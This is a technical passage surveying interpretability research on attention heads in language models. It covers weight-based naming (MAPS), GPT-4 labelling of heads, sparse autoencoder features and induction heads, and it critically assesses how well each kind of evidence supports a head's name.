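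Direct contributions alone would not have produced this division. Gao and Gao split the final margin into one term per head and MLP layer, and the terms added up to the model's margin to within 0.05 nats. In Qwen3-4B, on prompts with twelve examples, the average margin was 0.68. The attention heads of the last six layers contributed 0.66 of it, and those of the layers with most of the readers only 0.14. These numbers understate the readers' role. When Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of just twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer, those heads accounted for about 60% of the difference between the two prompts. The readers got their name from attention patterns, patching and ablation.

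Gao and Gao also separated a label from its surroundings more cleanly than swapping single words can. In one test they exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt, and in another they kept the labels but replaced one example sentence with one from the other class. They then patched either the keys or the values that eight strong readers use at the label positions. Keys affect where a head attends, and values determine what it copies.

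| Change to the prompt | Change in margin through the keys | Change in margin through the values |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The label acts mainly through what the reader heads copy, and the preceding sentence acts through where they attend. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08, so the effect depends on the sentence's class rather than its exact wording. A reader head therefore attends differently to the same token "foo" depending on the sentence before it, but still copies the label. Name movers also combine context-dependent attention with copying.

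No single head matters much in these models. In Qwen3-4B, no head wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, and removing any one head caused a drop of at most 0.14. Removing twenty readers together caused a drop of 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head in the layers tested changed the margin by more than 0.12, but removing the top 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90. Gao and Gao argue that for steps like these, the name should apply to a group of heads, described by what the group reads and writes.

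To test whether the named heads were enough, Gao and Gao kept 79 of them in Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of the other heads at the end of the prompt. This preserved about 60% of the margin. Part of the loss came from unnamed heads in the first twenty layers. Removing these lowered the margin by 0.29 nats with one pair of labels and 0.16 with another, roughly a quarter of the intact margin for each pair. With a later set of 189 named heads, the loss from unnamed heads in these layers fell to 0.17 and 0.07 nats.

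Gao and Gao tested all 640 heads in those layers one by one before settling on the set of 79, which includes the four heads with the largest effects. Only one of the 640 changed the margin by more than 0.03 nats, and 636 changed it by at most 0.02. They had expected the early heads that mattered to attend to the labels. Of the four with the largest effects, one attended almost entirely to the arrows between sentences and labels, two attended mostly to the new sentence, and one had no clear target. Removing all four together lowered the margin by at most 0.06 nats. They dropped their hypothesis and described the remainder as "six hundred effects of a few thousandths each", with no part that one could name.

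Testing one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for one another. In layers 22 and 23 of the same model, removing unnamed heads one at a time caused losses that added up to 0.01 nats with one pair of labels, while removing them together caused a loss of 0.36 nats. But Gao and Gao also removed the early heads in blocks of four layers, and no block's removal caused a loss of more than 0.11 nats. That makes a large hidden group unlikely, though a small one could still account for much of a block's loss.

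## Names read from the weights alone

All the names so far came from running text through a model, and head 10.7 has several because different studies used different texts. Researchers can also read a head's function directly from its weights. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used on name movers comes close to this, but only for people's names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extends the idea to the whole vocabulary and to every head in a model, using a method called MAPS.

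### A table from every token to every other

MAPS treats a head as a large table, with a row for each token the head might read and a column for each token whose score it might change. If $e_s$ is the embedding of token $s$ and $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, the entry for the pair is

$$M_{st} = u_t \cdot W_{OV}\, e_s .$$

This is the direct logit effect without the parts that depend on the text. The formula leaves out the attention weight and the final normalisation, and it uses the embedding in place of the running vector. In the invented "Visit Paris," example, the OV circuit turns "Paris" into (8, 2), so the "Paris" row has 9 under "France" and 2 under "Texas". Multiplying 9 by the attention weight of 0.3 and dividing by the scale of 2 gives the earlier direct effect of 1.35. GPT-2 xl has about 50,000 tokens, so the table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries.

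For five of their six models, Elhelo and Geva first passed the raw embedding through the model's first MLP layer, except for heads in the first attention layer, which come before that MLP. The result still depends only on the token. They skipped this step for the sixth model, Llama-3.1 70B, because the results were better without it.

### Scoring a head for capitals

To score a head in GPT-2 xl on the relation "country to capital", Elhelo and Geva use 43 pairs, such as France and Paris, in which each word is a single token. They take the "France" row, sort its scores and check whether "Paris" is among the ten highest. They do the same for the other 42 countries, and the head's score is the share of pairs that pass:

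$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs for relation $R$, $M_s$ is the row for token $s$, and $k$ is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, because their larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. The test for copying is stricter, with $k$ set to 1, or 3 for Llama. Using the lowest scores in each row instead finds heads that suppress the capital.

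A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, so it can be named for mapping countries to capitals after getting only seven of 43 right. Chance rarely produces such a score, though. Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones in each layer. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices reached the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. No random matrix reached it in the other five models.

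Comparing heads with random matrices doesn't rule out a head that raises the logits of any word connected with a country. If such a head ranks "Paris" eighth, behind "French" and "Europe", it gets the same credit as one that ranks "Paris" first. This may be part of why so many heads pass in GPT-2 xl, including 60 for capitals and 50 for a country's language.

The full study covers 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1. The relations include facts, grammar, translation and simple operations such as giving a word's first letter. Most of the heads that passed are in the middle and upper layers.

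A fixed list of relations misses anything not on it, so Elhelo and Geva also tried to name heads without one. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV circuit stretches most, listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. (*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) instead took the largest entries in the table, which favours tokens with long embeddings and can fill the list from a single row.) GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads. For example, one head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", and another maps "Roosevelt" to 1943 and "Napoleon" to 1800.

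The 62% is probably too high. Five graduate students checked the results for 272 heads and found that GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its mistakes, it described a pattern that they couldn't see. If those rates hold for all the heads, the true share is about 47%. Each description is also based on 30 of about 50,000 rows, so it has the same weakness as any list of strongest examples.

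### Checking the scores in the running model

Elhelo and Geva then ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and computed the same score from each head's output at the last word. They did this once with the head free to attend anywhere and once with its attention forced onto that word. For capitals in GPT-2 xl, the correlation across heads between this score and the one computed from the weights was 0.98 with forced attention and 0.88 without it. The correlation fell more for other relations, from 0.86 to 0.57 for name copying in Pythia 12B and from 0.67 to 0.36 for a word's last letter in Llama-3.1 8B. Elhelo and Geva take such drops as a sign that some heads perform different operations in different contexts.

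They also tested whether the heads matter for the model's answers by giving it prompts such as "The capital of France is" and setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads.

| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing relation heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
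| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The result for capitals in Pythia 12B is striking and fairly specific, since accuracy on two control tasks stayed at about 0.9. Removing the heads for comparatives was less specific, lowering accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The Llama models could still complete some relations after the removal of every head with a score above zero. Other heads may have compensated, or the models may reach those answers in a way the table doesn't capture.

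Even the strong results support the ranking better than they support the names. Elhelo and Geva removed 75 heads from Pythia 12B, but only 31 heads in that model reach the 15% threshold for capitals. More than half of the removed heads therefore don't qualify as capital heads under MAPS. The test also removes heads as a group, so it can't show that any particular head is named correctly.

### Antonym heads

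By the MAPS criterion, each of the six models has between 5 and 15 heads that map a word to its opposite. A separate study covered only these antonym heads, in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. It used 54 pairs (108 words), such as "hot" and "cold". The procedure multiplies each word's vector, taken after the first MLP layer, by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and keeps only the logits for those 108 words. A head's score is the share of words whose opposite gets the highest logit.

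The best head in Pythia-1b scored a little over 60%, and some of its misses are arguable, such as pairing "loud" with "soft" where the list has "quiet". Eleven of the 13 models have antonym heads, judging by visual inspection of the resulting tables. In the other two, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the highest-scoring heads raise every word in the same category, including both synonyms and antonyms. Such a head could still pass the MAPS test, which only requires the antonym to be in the top ten.

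The ablation test used a text in which each line holds a word and its opposite. The researcher mean-ablated one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second word. In two of the four models tested, ablating the head with the highest weight score worsened prediction the most, and its effect was generally large in the others. But the model learns the repeated pattern from earlier lines, so heads that pick up such patterns would matter here too. The study didn't establish what the other influential heads were doing.

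Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) include a similar test of successor heads, which map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "2" to "3". In an 18-layer model, the best head by weights gave the right successor for about 80% of the tokens tested. The top three heads by weights ranked first, third and fifth by ablation. The heads ranked second and fourth by ablation had low weight scores, so the weights alone would not have identified them. They were in earlier layers and may have been supplying the later heads with information.

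Anthropic also lists ways a high weight score can mislead. The head may never attend to the tokens in question, its output may be too small to change the answer, or the head may matter mainly through later layers, where its output has a different effect.

### What the head writes and when it attends

The MAPS table describes a head in purely lexical terms. It has one row per token, so the entry for "Paris" and "France" is the same whether the passage is about Normandy or Dallas. A contextual head also has a table, but it shows only what the head would write if it attended to a token whose vector still resembled its embedding.

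Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small shows how much a name read from the weights alone can leave out. Its score for copying names is 0.88 when computed from the weights, but only 0.23 when the model runs on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name. When the prompt instead gives examples of names mapped to themselves, such as "John->John", the score rises to 0.92. The weights are the same in both cases, but how much the head attends to the name changes.

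Using MAPS, Elhelo and Geva found 21 name-copying heads in GPT-2 small besides the three name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, including six of the latter's backup heads. They tested the heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified by forcing their attention onto the name, and the scores from the weights correlated at 0.94 with the scores from running the model. So these heads seem to copy names when they attend to them. MAPS doesn't examine the QK circuit, so it can't show whether they do this often enough in ordinary text to deserve the label.

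MAPS also correctly classifies head 10.7 as suppressing the names it reads, but no row of the table can show that the suppression depends on what the model is about to predict.

### Does a deep layer still receive the token?

The table also assumes that a head in a late layer reads something like the token's embedding, although every layer in between has added to that embedding. The forced-attention test helps check this assumption because, once a head attends only to "England", the main remaining difference between the table and the running model is the vector the head reads. The correlation of 0.98 for capitals in GPT-2 xl is therefore good evidence that the assumption works there. Successor heads give similar evidence, since Anthropic got sensible results for late heads from vectors taken near the start of the model.

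*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that after one layer, the input token typically accounts for only 30.6% of the vector at its own position, though it was usually still the largest single contributor and could often be identified from the vector. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found signs of the wider context in the first layer's output in six recent models, even after removing the direction of the token's embedding. *TIDE* (2026) treats the fading of token identity as a design flaw and proposes supplying it again at every layer.

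The assumption fails most clearly for words made of several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover nearby tokens from a running vector. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply at the last token of such words and of multi-token names, but not at other tokens. The table's row for "astern" is therefore a poor guide to what a later head reads at the end of "northeastern".

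Elhelo and Geva partly answer this by repeating the correlation test with source words of several tokens, in three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than with single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. For capitals in GPT-2 xl with forced attention, it was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for single tokens. This fits with erasure if the model replaces the pieces with a vector for the whole word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers some support by showing that when models receive words split into characters, many of the whole-word tokens can be read back from the running vectors using the input embeddings. If country names work the same way, a row of the table describes a word better than it describes a literal token.

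But prompts such as "This is a document about England" contain little context that could change what "England" means. A harder test would put "Paris" in a passage about Texas, force the head to attend to it, and check whether the head still promotes "France". Without such tests, the high correlations support the table only for words in neutral contexts and don't show how much context can change what a head writes.

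Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that MAPS covers only the OV circuit and ignores the head's bias terms. They propose adapting it to the QK circuit, and the correlations suggest that ignoring the biases does little harm. A larger limit is that MAPS can only express functions as pairs of tokens, so it misses heads that track positions or idioms. It also finds less in early layers, whose outputs may serve later layers without resembling any output word. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this as the main weakness of reading vectors through the output vocabulary. Even in the middle and late layers, where the top tokens are easier to interpret, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that it was hard to infer a head's specific function from them.

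## Names from the strongest examples: the heads of GPT-2

A table computed from the weights cannot show how a head responds to context, so researchers have to run text through the model to find out. They have tried several ways of choosing which passages to read.

### One neuron on two sets of sentences

An early study of a neuron showed that the strongest examples can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an older language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer looked like song titles. But when they used 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. They called this an interpretability illusion and advised researchers to run such experiments on several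 datasets.

Like neuron 221, other neurons showed different patterns in different datasets. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, where a pattern is any property that a set of sentences share. It also notes that BERT's sentence vectors cluster by dataset, which suggests how the illusion arises. A neuron's activation measures how far a vector lies along one direction. Within one dataset, the sentences furthest along that direction may be close neighbours that share a topic for some unrelated reason. Another dataset lies in a different region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction may share a different topic. Any ranking of a head's outputs along a direction carries the same risk.

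### Prompts that lead to the same word

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, chose their passages using the neurons that a head activates. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and searched its last five layers for MLP neurons whose output weights line up with the vector of a single word. When such a neuron is highly active, the model usually predicts that word. They ran 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text and code, through the model and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most. They then trimmed each passage from the start as far as they could while keeping at least 80% of the neuron's activation.

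Neo and colleagues measured how strongly each head activates the neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. This is like a direct logit effect with a neuron in place of the output layer, so it captures one of the indirect routes that the direct effect misses. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. For each head that was active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts, they gave GPT-4 the prompts where the head was active and the prompts where it was inactive, and asked what made the head active.

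This is a clear improvement on a plain list of strongest examples, because the model is about to predict the same word in both groups. That word can't explain the difference, so GPT-4 has to look for an explanation in the context. For a neuron that predicts "as", one head was active on prompts such as "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but inactive on "other kinds of work, such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". GPT-4's label was "Phrases indicating an approximate point in time, a potential range, or a comparison", followed by a mention of speed or level.

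That label is about meaning, but the examples also fit two simpler rules. Both active prompts contain an earlier "as", and neither inactive prompt does, at least as printed. The head might therefore be copying an earlier "as", or it might be detecting the frame "as … as", which is how Neo and colleagues describe it. A prompt like "As a child she liked games such as" would distinguish these two rules, because it has the earlier word without the frame. Changing "so long as" to "as long as" wouldn't, because it adds both at once. "As well as" would test the label itself, because it has the frame but no quantity.

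There is better evidence that other heads respond to context. Two heads activate a neuron for "number", one in rankings such as "peaked at number one" and the other after words like "mobile", "account" and "passport". No single neighbouring word explains the second head's activity, although a head that had only learned a list of such words would behave the same way.

### Scoring GPT-4's labels

Neo and colleagues scored each label by how well it predicts the head's activity on new prompts. They collected ten more strongly activating prompts for the neuron, gave GPT-4 only the label, and asked whether the head would be active on each. The score is

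$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of prompts that GPT-4 correctly called active and inactive. $FP$ is the number it wrongly called active, and $FN$ the number it wrongly called inactive. Random guessing gives about 0.5 on average.

Neo and colleagues describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Those rates divide by how many prompts really are active or inactive, but the formula divides by how many GPT-4 called active or inactive. The difference matters for very broad labels. Suppose a head is active on eight of the ten prompts, and its label is so vague that GPT-4 calls all ten active. The formula's first fraction is then 0.8 and its second is undefined. In such cases they use the remaining fraction, so the label scores 0.8, whereas the average of the true rates would be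 0.5. If the head were active on only two prompts, the same label would score 0.2. Such errors may largely cancel in an average over many heads, but they make a high score for any one head hard to trust.

The mean score in GPT-2 Large was only 0.575 with 20 prompts per explanation, 0.571 with 10 and 0.565 with 30. When Neo and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons in each of the last five layers, more of the scores were low. In the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models they tried, the mean was again above the random baseline. So choosing word-predicting neurons helps, and some labels predict a head's behaviour on new text, but the typical label is only slightly better than a guess.

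Ablation gave similar results. Setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the neuron's word more on prompts where the head was active than on those where it was inactive. The difference was statistically clear in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest this may be because similar heads are active in the same contexts, or because backup heads take over, as in the names task. The result supports the link between a head and a word, but it doesn't test GPT-4's wording, because a head that contributes to the word would pass this test whatever label GPT-4 gave it.

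### Why repeated phrases defeated the labels

One group of heads was active only when a prompt repeated a phrase and the next word in the repetition would be the one the neuron predicts. For a neuron that predicts "there", one prompt contained "How many minutes are there" and then the start of the same question. Another repeated a phrase about people willing to "shell out huge amounts of money to go there".

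Each prompt repeats a different phrase, so the prompts share a relation between two parts of the same prompt but no common phrase. GPT-4 looked for shared wording or subject matter and produced labels such as "a more complex context or multiple ideas". At other times it attributed the activity to the length of the prompts. The prompts were longer, but often because the cutting step had to keep an earlier copy of a phrase that the neuron depended on. Removing that copy would have lowered the neuron's activation.

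GPT-4 missed the repetition when given no worked examples. A newer model might detect it, since it is visible in the text. But relations within a prompt are generally hard to see in a list of strongest examples. A shared topic such as money is easy to spot across twenty prompts, but prompts that each repeat something different look unrelated until someone compares the parts of each one.

### Does a mixed dataset avoid the illusion?

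Neo and colleagues give two reasons why their method may avoid the interpretability illusion. First, a neuron tied to one output word is more likely to behave consistently than the general neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Second, the Pile combines many smaller datasets, and in the 50 neuron-head pairs they checked, each pair's prompts came from at least two of these datasets, usually three to five. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

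The first reason supports the neuron's name better than the head's. "Predicts 'as'" may be true of the neuron in all text, but the method examines the head only on the 20 prompts that most activate that neuron, and the head may do something else in other text. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found the illusion by reading a separate list for each dataset. A single list from a mixed collection contains only the strongest cases overall, so it may omit a second pattern with slightly lower activations. Neo and colleagues list this reliance on the strongest activations among their limitations.

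Each of their labels also describes a head's effect on one neuron, so a head that activates ten such neurons could have ten labels. The method doesn't combine them into a name for the head.

### A label for each of the 144 heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to describe every head in GPT-2 small. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, represent something a person can recognise, such as "this text is about pets". Most of the GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 features.

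The autoencoder works on the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, joined end to end before the matrix $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. A feature's direction therefore has 12 slices, one for each head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For example, if a layer had two heads with slices of length 0.8 and 0.6, the first head's share would be 0.8/1.4, or 57%. For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest shares and looked for a common theme. The display for each feature showed its 20 strongest examples, its direct logit effects, the words the heads read to produce it, and some random examples with weaker activations. The random examples help check a label, because one that fits only the strongest activations should fail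 on them.

All ten features were closely related in 14 heads. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, and 4 had features in exactly two categories. The remaining 118 were more mixed. From this, Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform at least two tasks. They checked one head, 10.2, without the dictionary. Its features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. When they built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, ablating 10.2 hurt performance the most on both.

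The method also recovered several known heads. Head 10.7 contributed most to features that lower the score of an earlier word, and two of the name movers contributed most to features that predict a name from the text. Many of the new descriptions are looser, such as "reasoning and justification" phrases for head 7.9, whose features involve wording like "of which", "just because" and "we believe".

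The 90% is a rough figure. Kissane and colleagues call it a lower bound because a few unrelated features are enough to show that a head does several jobs, while ten related ones are only weak evidence that it does just one. The figure also depends on how broadly a job is defined. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the subject of a text and raise the logits of related words, but the annotator classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects are unrelated. Kissane and colleagues accept that "context head" would be a reasonable single name for it, and merging categories in this way would lower the 90%.

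Ten features per head is also a small sample, only 120 per layer or about half a per cent of a typical dictionary. The formula ranks features by how exclusively they belong to a head, so a rare feature that one head writes alone ranks above a common one that it shares with other heads. The list could therefore omit a head's main job. The dictionaries for the later layers may also be incomplete. Replacing the outputs of layers 7 to 11 with the autoencoders' reconstructions disrupted the names task, and Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late dictionaries lack some of the features of the copy suppression heads.

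### Two heads that follow repetition

The survey was more convincing where it led to an experiment. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and both attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current text. Their strongest examples could look alike, because a long repeated passage contains both short and long matches. But the top features of 5.1 were active mostly where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. Kissane and colleagues guessed that 5.1 needs a long match and that 5.5 needs only one token.

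They first tested this on sequences of random tokens, measuring how much attention each head gave to the token after the earlier copy. With a match of one token, this attention was below 0.3 for head 5.1 and about 0.7 for head 5.5. With a match of two or more, head 5.1's attention rose above 0.7. Random tokens have no meaning in common, so the match itself must be responsible for the attention.

They then took real passages in which two tokens, A and B, occurred together twice, and replaced the second A with a random token. The current token, B, stayed the same, as did the token the heads should attend to. Head 5.1's average attention to that token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

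This token swap test works because the researchers already had a rule for which token to change. The swap alone would not show that 5.1 responds to a match, since a head that depends on a particular A would react in the same way. The random sequences make that explanation very unlikely. Together, the two experiments show that 5.1 is contextual in that its attention depends on whether the preceding tokens match.

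### The word "and" in the names task

The features also corrected part of the account of the names task. The original study found that the model avoids the repeated name largely by tracking where that name first appeared, but left open how it represents that position. Kissane and colleagues removed features from layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered. All three were active on repeated words, depending on whether the first copy came before or after "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store", the model would track that "John" came after "and".

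To test this, they ran altered prompts and copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" into the original run. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added filler text before the sentence and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%.

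So swapping one word did far more damage than changing every name and most of the positions. The idea of swapping "and" came from reading the examples for the features, since the names that the heads attend to give no reason to try it. Kissane and colleagues propose that the position signal contains only which side of "and" a name is on, which seems slightly too strong. Other replacements preserved anything from 29%, for "including", to 68%, for "plus", but they should do roughly equal damage if only the token "and" counted. The heads may respond in different degrees to any word that joins two names.

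### When the rule fits but the prediction doesn't

A label can also be too broad because it doesn't account for the rest of the text. Kissane and colleagues closely examined one feature in GELU-2L, a small two-layer model. The feature activates on a token if "board" came right after that token earlier in the text. For example, if "blackboard" has already appeared, the feature activates at the next "black" and raises the score of "board".

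They tried to disprove this description in two ways. First, they gave the model a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk", where "board" is the obvious next word but hasn't appeared before. The feature stayed inactive until they added an earlier "chalkboard". Second, they used repeated random text, and the feature responded only to repetitions that led to "board". So the feature needs both the word and the repetition.

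Kissane and colleagues then wrote a simple rule for the pattern and ran it over a million tokens. In 68 places the rule applied but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and found that "board" was clearly not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because other repetitions pointed more strongly to a different word. In one piece of code that fits the pattern, "on" comes before "Board" in one line but before "Challenge", "Offer" and other words in the lines after it, so "Board" is a poor guess for what comes next.

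These 68 cases show that the rule is too simple, not that the feature failed. "'Board' is likely because of an earlier repetition" describes the feature better than "'board' once followed this token". A researcher who tested only the strongest examples would miss the difference, because the rule and the prediction agree in those examples. There were also errors in the other direction, since the feature matched the rule closely at high activations but also responded to text that didn't fit the rule at low ones. Kissane and colleagues attribute some of these cases to looser repetitions that the rule missed.

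Nearly all of this feature's activity comes from one induction head, which also contributes to hundreds of similar features for other words. A name based on "board" would describe one of the head's outputs rather than the rule it follows.

### Ranking examples by what the model loses

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, chose examples by how much damage removing a head causes. They studied how heads develop during training, using a measure of complexity based on how much the loss rises when a head's weights shift slightly. To check whether heads with similar functions develop alike, they needed names that didn't depend on this measure. Their model was much simpler than GPT-2, with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers.

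They mean-ablated each head, ran 100,000 text samples, and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then assigned each token to the first category it fitted, checking for repeated sequences, then pairs such as brackets, quotation marks or "neither … nor", then set phrases with a gap in the middle, and finally ordinary set phrases.

Like any ablation, this captures indirect effects, but the ranking selects only tokens where the head helps. For a head like 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the list would include texts where suppressing a copied word improves the prediction, but not the names task, where suppression makes the prediction worse.

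Wang, Hoogland and colleagues named each head after its largest category, however small. In their example, a head with 30% of its tokens in the bracket category, 10% and 20% in the two phrase categories, and 40% unexplained would count as a bracket head. They acknowledge that the unexplained tokens could follow a pattern missing from their list, so they also read samples of those tokens.

| Head | Tokens in the bracket category | What Wang, Hoogland and colleagues concluded |
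|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | Matches brackets, quotation marks and other symbols |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | Matches word pairs such as "neither … nor", and also completes abbreviations |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | Supports bracket matching |

All three heads count as bracket heads, although the evidence for the first is far stronger. Head 1:3 also had 32.6% of its tokens in the category of phrases with a gap, so the name leaves out a second function nearly as large as the one it describes. Reading the unexplained tokens for head 0:7 helped, because many involved quotation marks that the program had misread, or similar structures such as capitalised text between runs of spaces.

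Head 0:7 also shows a limit of ranking examples by the damage from removing a head. Its list resembles that of 1:5, but 1:5 attends mainly to the opening bracket, while the attention of 0:7 is more spread out. Path patching suggested that for nested brackets, 1:5 relies on the outputs of 0:7 and other first-layer heads. When one head uses another's output, removing either can raise the loss on the same tokens, so the two lists look alike. Earlier in training, at 8,500 steps, removing 0:7 affected a different set of phrases, and the name would not have fitted then.

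The model's two induction heads would get the same name if judged only by their behaviour on repeated sequences, but their effects differ with the kind of text. The tokens whose predictions worsened most without head 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, and changing its weights affected predictions in code more than changing the other head's weights did. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore labelled it an induction head for code.

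### Clustering whole attention patterns

A more recent method doesn't use a list of strongest examples. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They treated a head's attention weights over 256 tokens as a picture and trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of such pictures. They then used the image model to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar lists separately for each head.

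They ran 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, such as predicting a variable name or a closing bracket in Java, which gave about 110,000 pictures per head, taken equally from correct and incorrect predictions. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier methods, because a head's ordinary behaviour counts as much as its most extreme. In the 3B model, most heads had only a few groups. Some heads in the 7B and 15B models had many, and the 7B model had more such heads than the 15B. Random tokens produced few recognisable shapes, which suggests that most of the patterns reflect something in the code.

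The number of groups is not a reliable count of the heads' functions. Heads with different functions can produce the same diagonal stripe, and Katzy and colleagues found that their method separated similar square shapes by size. The pictures also don't show what a head writes, so a head that copies a word and one that suppresses it could look identical.

Katzy and colleagues did show that the groups carry some information about the model's behaviour. A classifier given the group of each head's picture could tell whether the model's prediction was correct with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with about 50% for guessing. Setting a few of the most informative heads to zero corrected more predictions than it spoiled, but removing too many spoiled all the correct ones. These results don't explain what a head responds to, and they present the method as a way to find heads that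 deserve closer study that takes little computation.

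## Heads that copy words and heads that copy meanings

The name "induction head" is among the best supported in the field. It describes a relation between tokens rather than a particular word, so it is a good example for studying what evidence such a name needs.

### Induction step by step

Given the text "We met at the north gate. An hour later, the north", an induction head raises the score of "gate" as the next word. In the usual notation, "north" is A, "gate" is B, and the head continues A B … A with B.

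This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the running vector at "gate" records that "north" came just before. In the later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "north". This query matches the key at "gate" because of the information the previous token head wrote there, so the induction head attends to "gate". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of "gate".

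The head attends to "gate" because of the word before it, and would attend to "door" or "wind" if either followed that same word. A one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier head to record the preceding token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and it raises that token's logit, which they call copying. They stress that the head does this whatever the tokens are. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses random tokens partly so that the ordinary statistics of text, such as "gate" often following "north", can't explain the result.

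Researchers often score prefix matching and copying separately. The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, so a head that attends only there scores 1. The copying score comes from the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. Positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token tends to raise that token's logit, and an ideal copying head scores 1.

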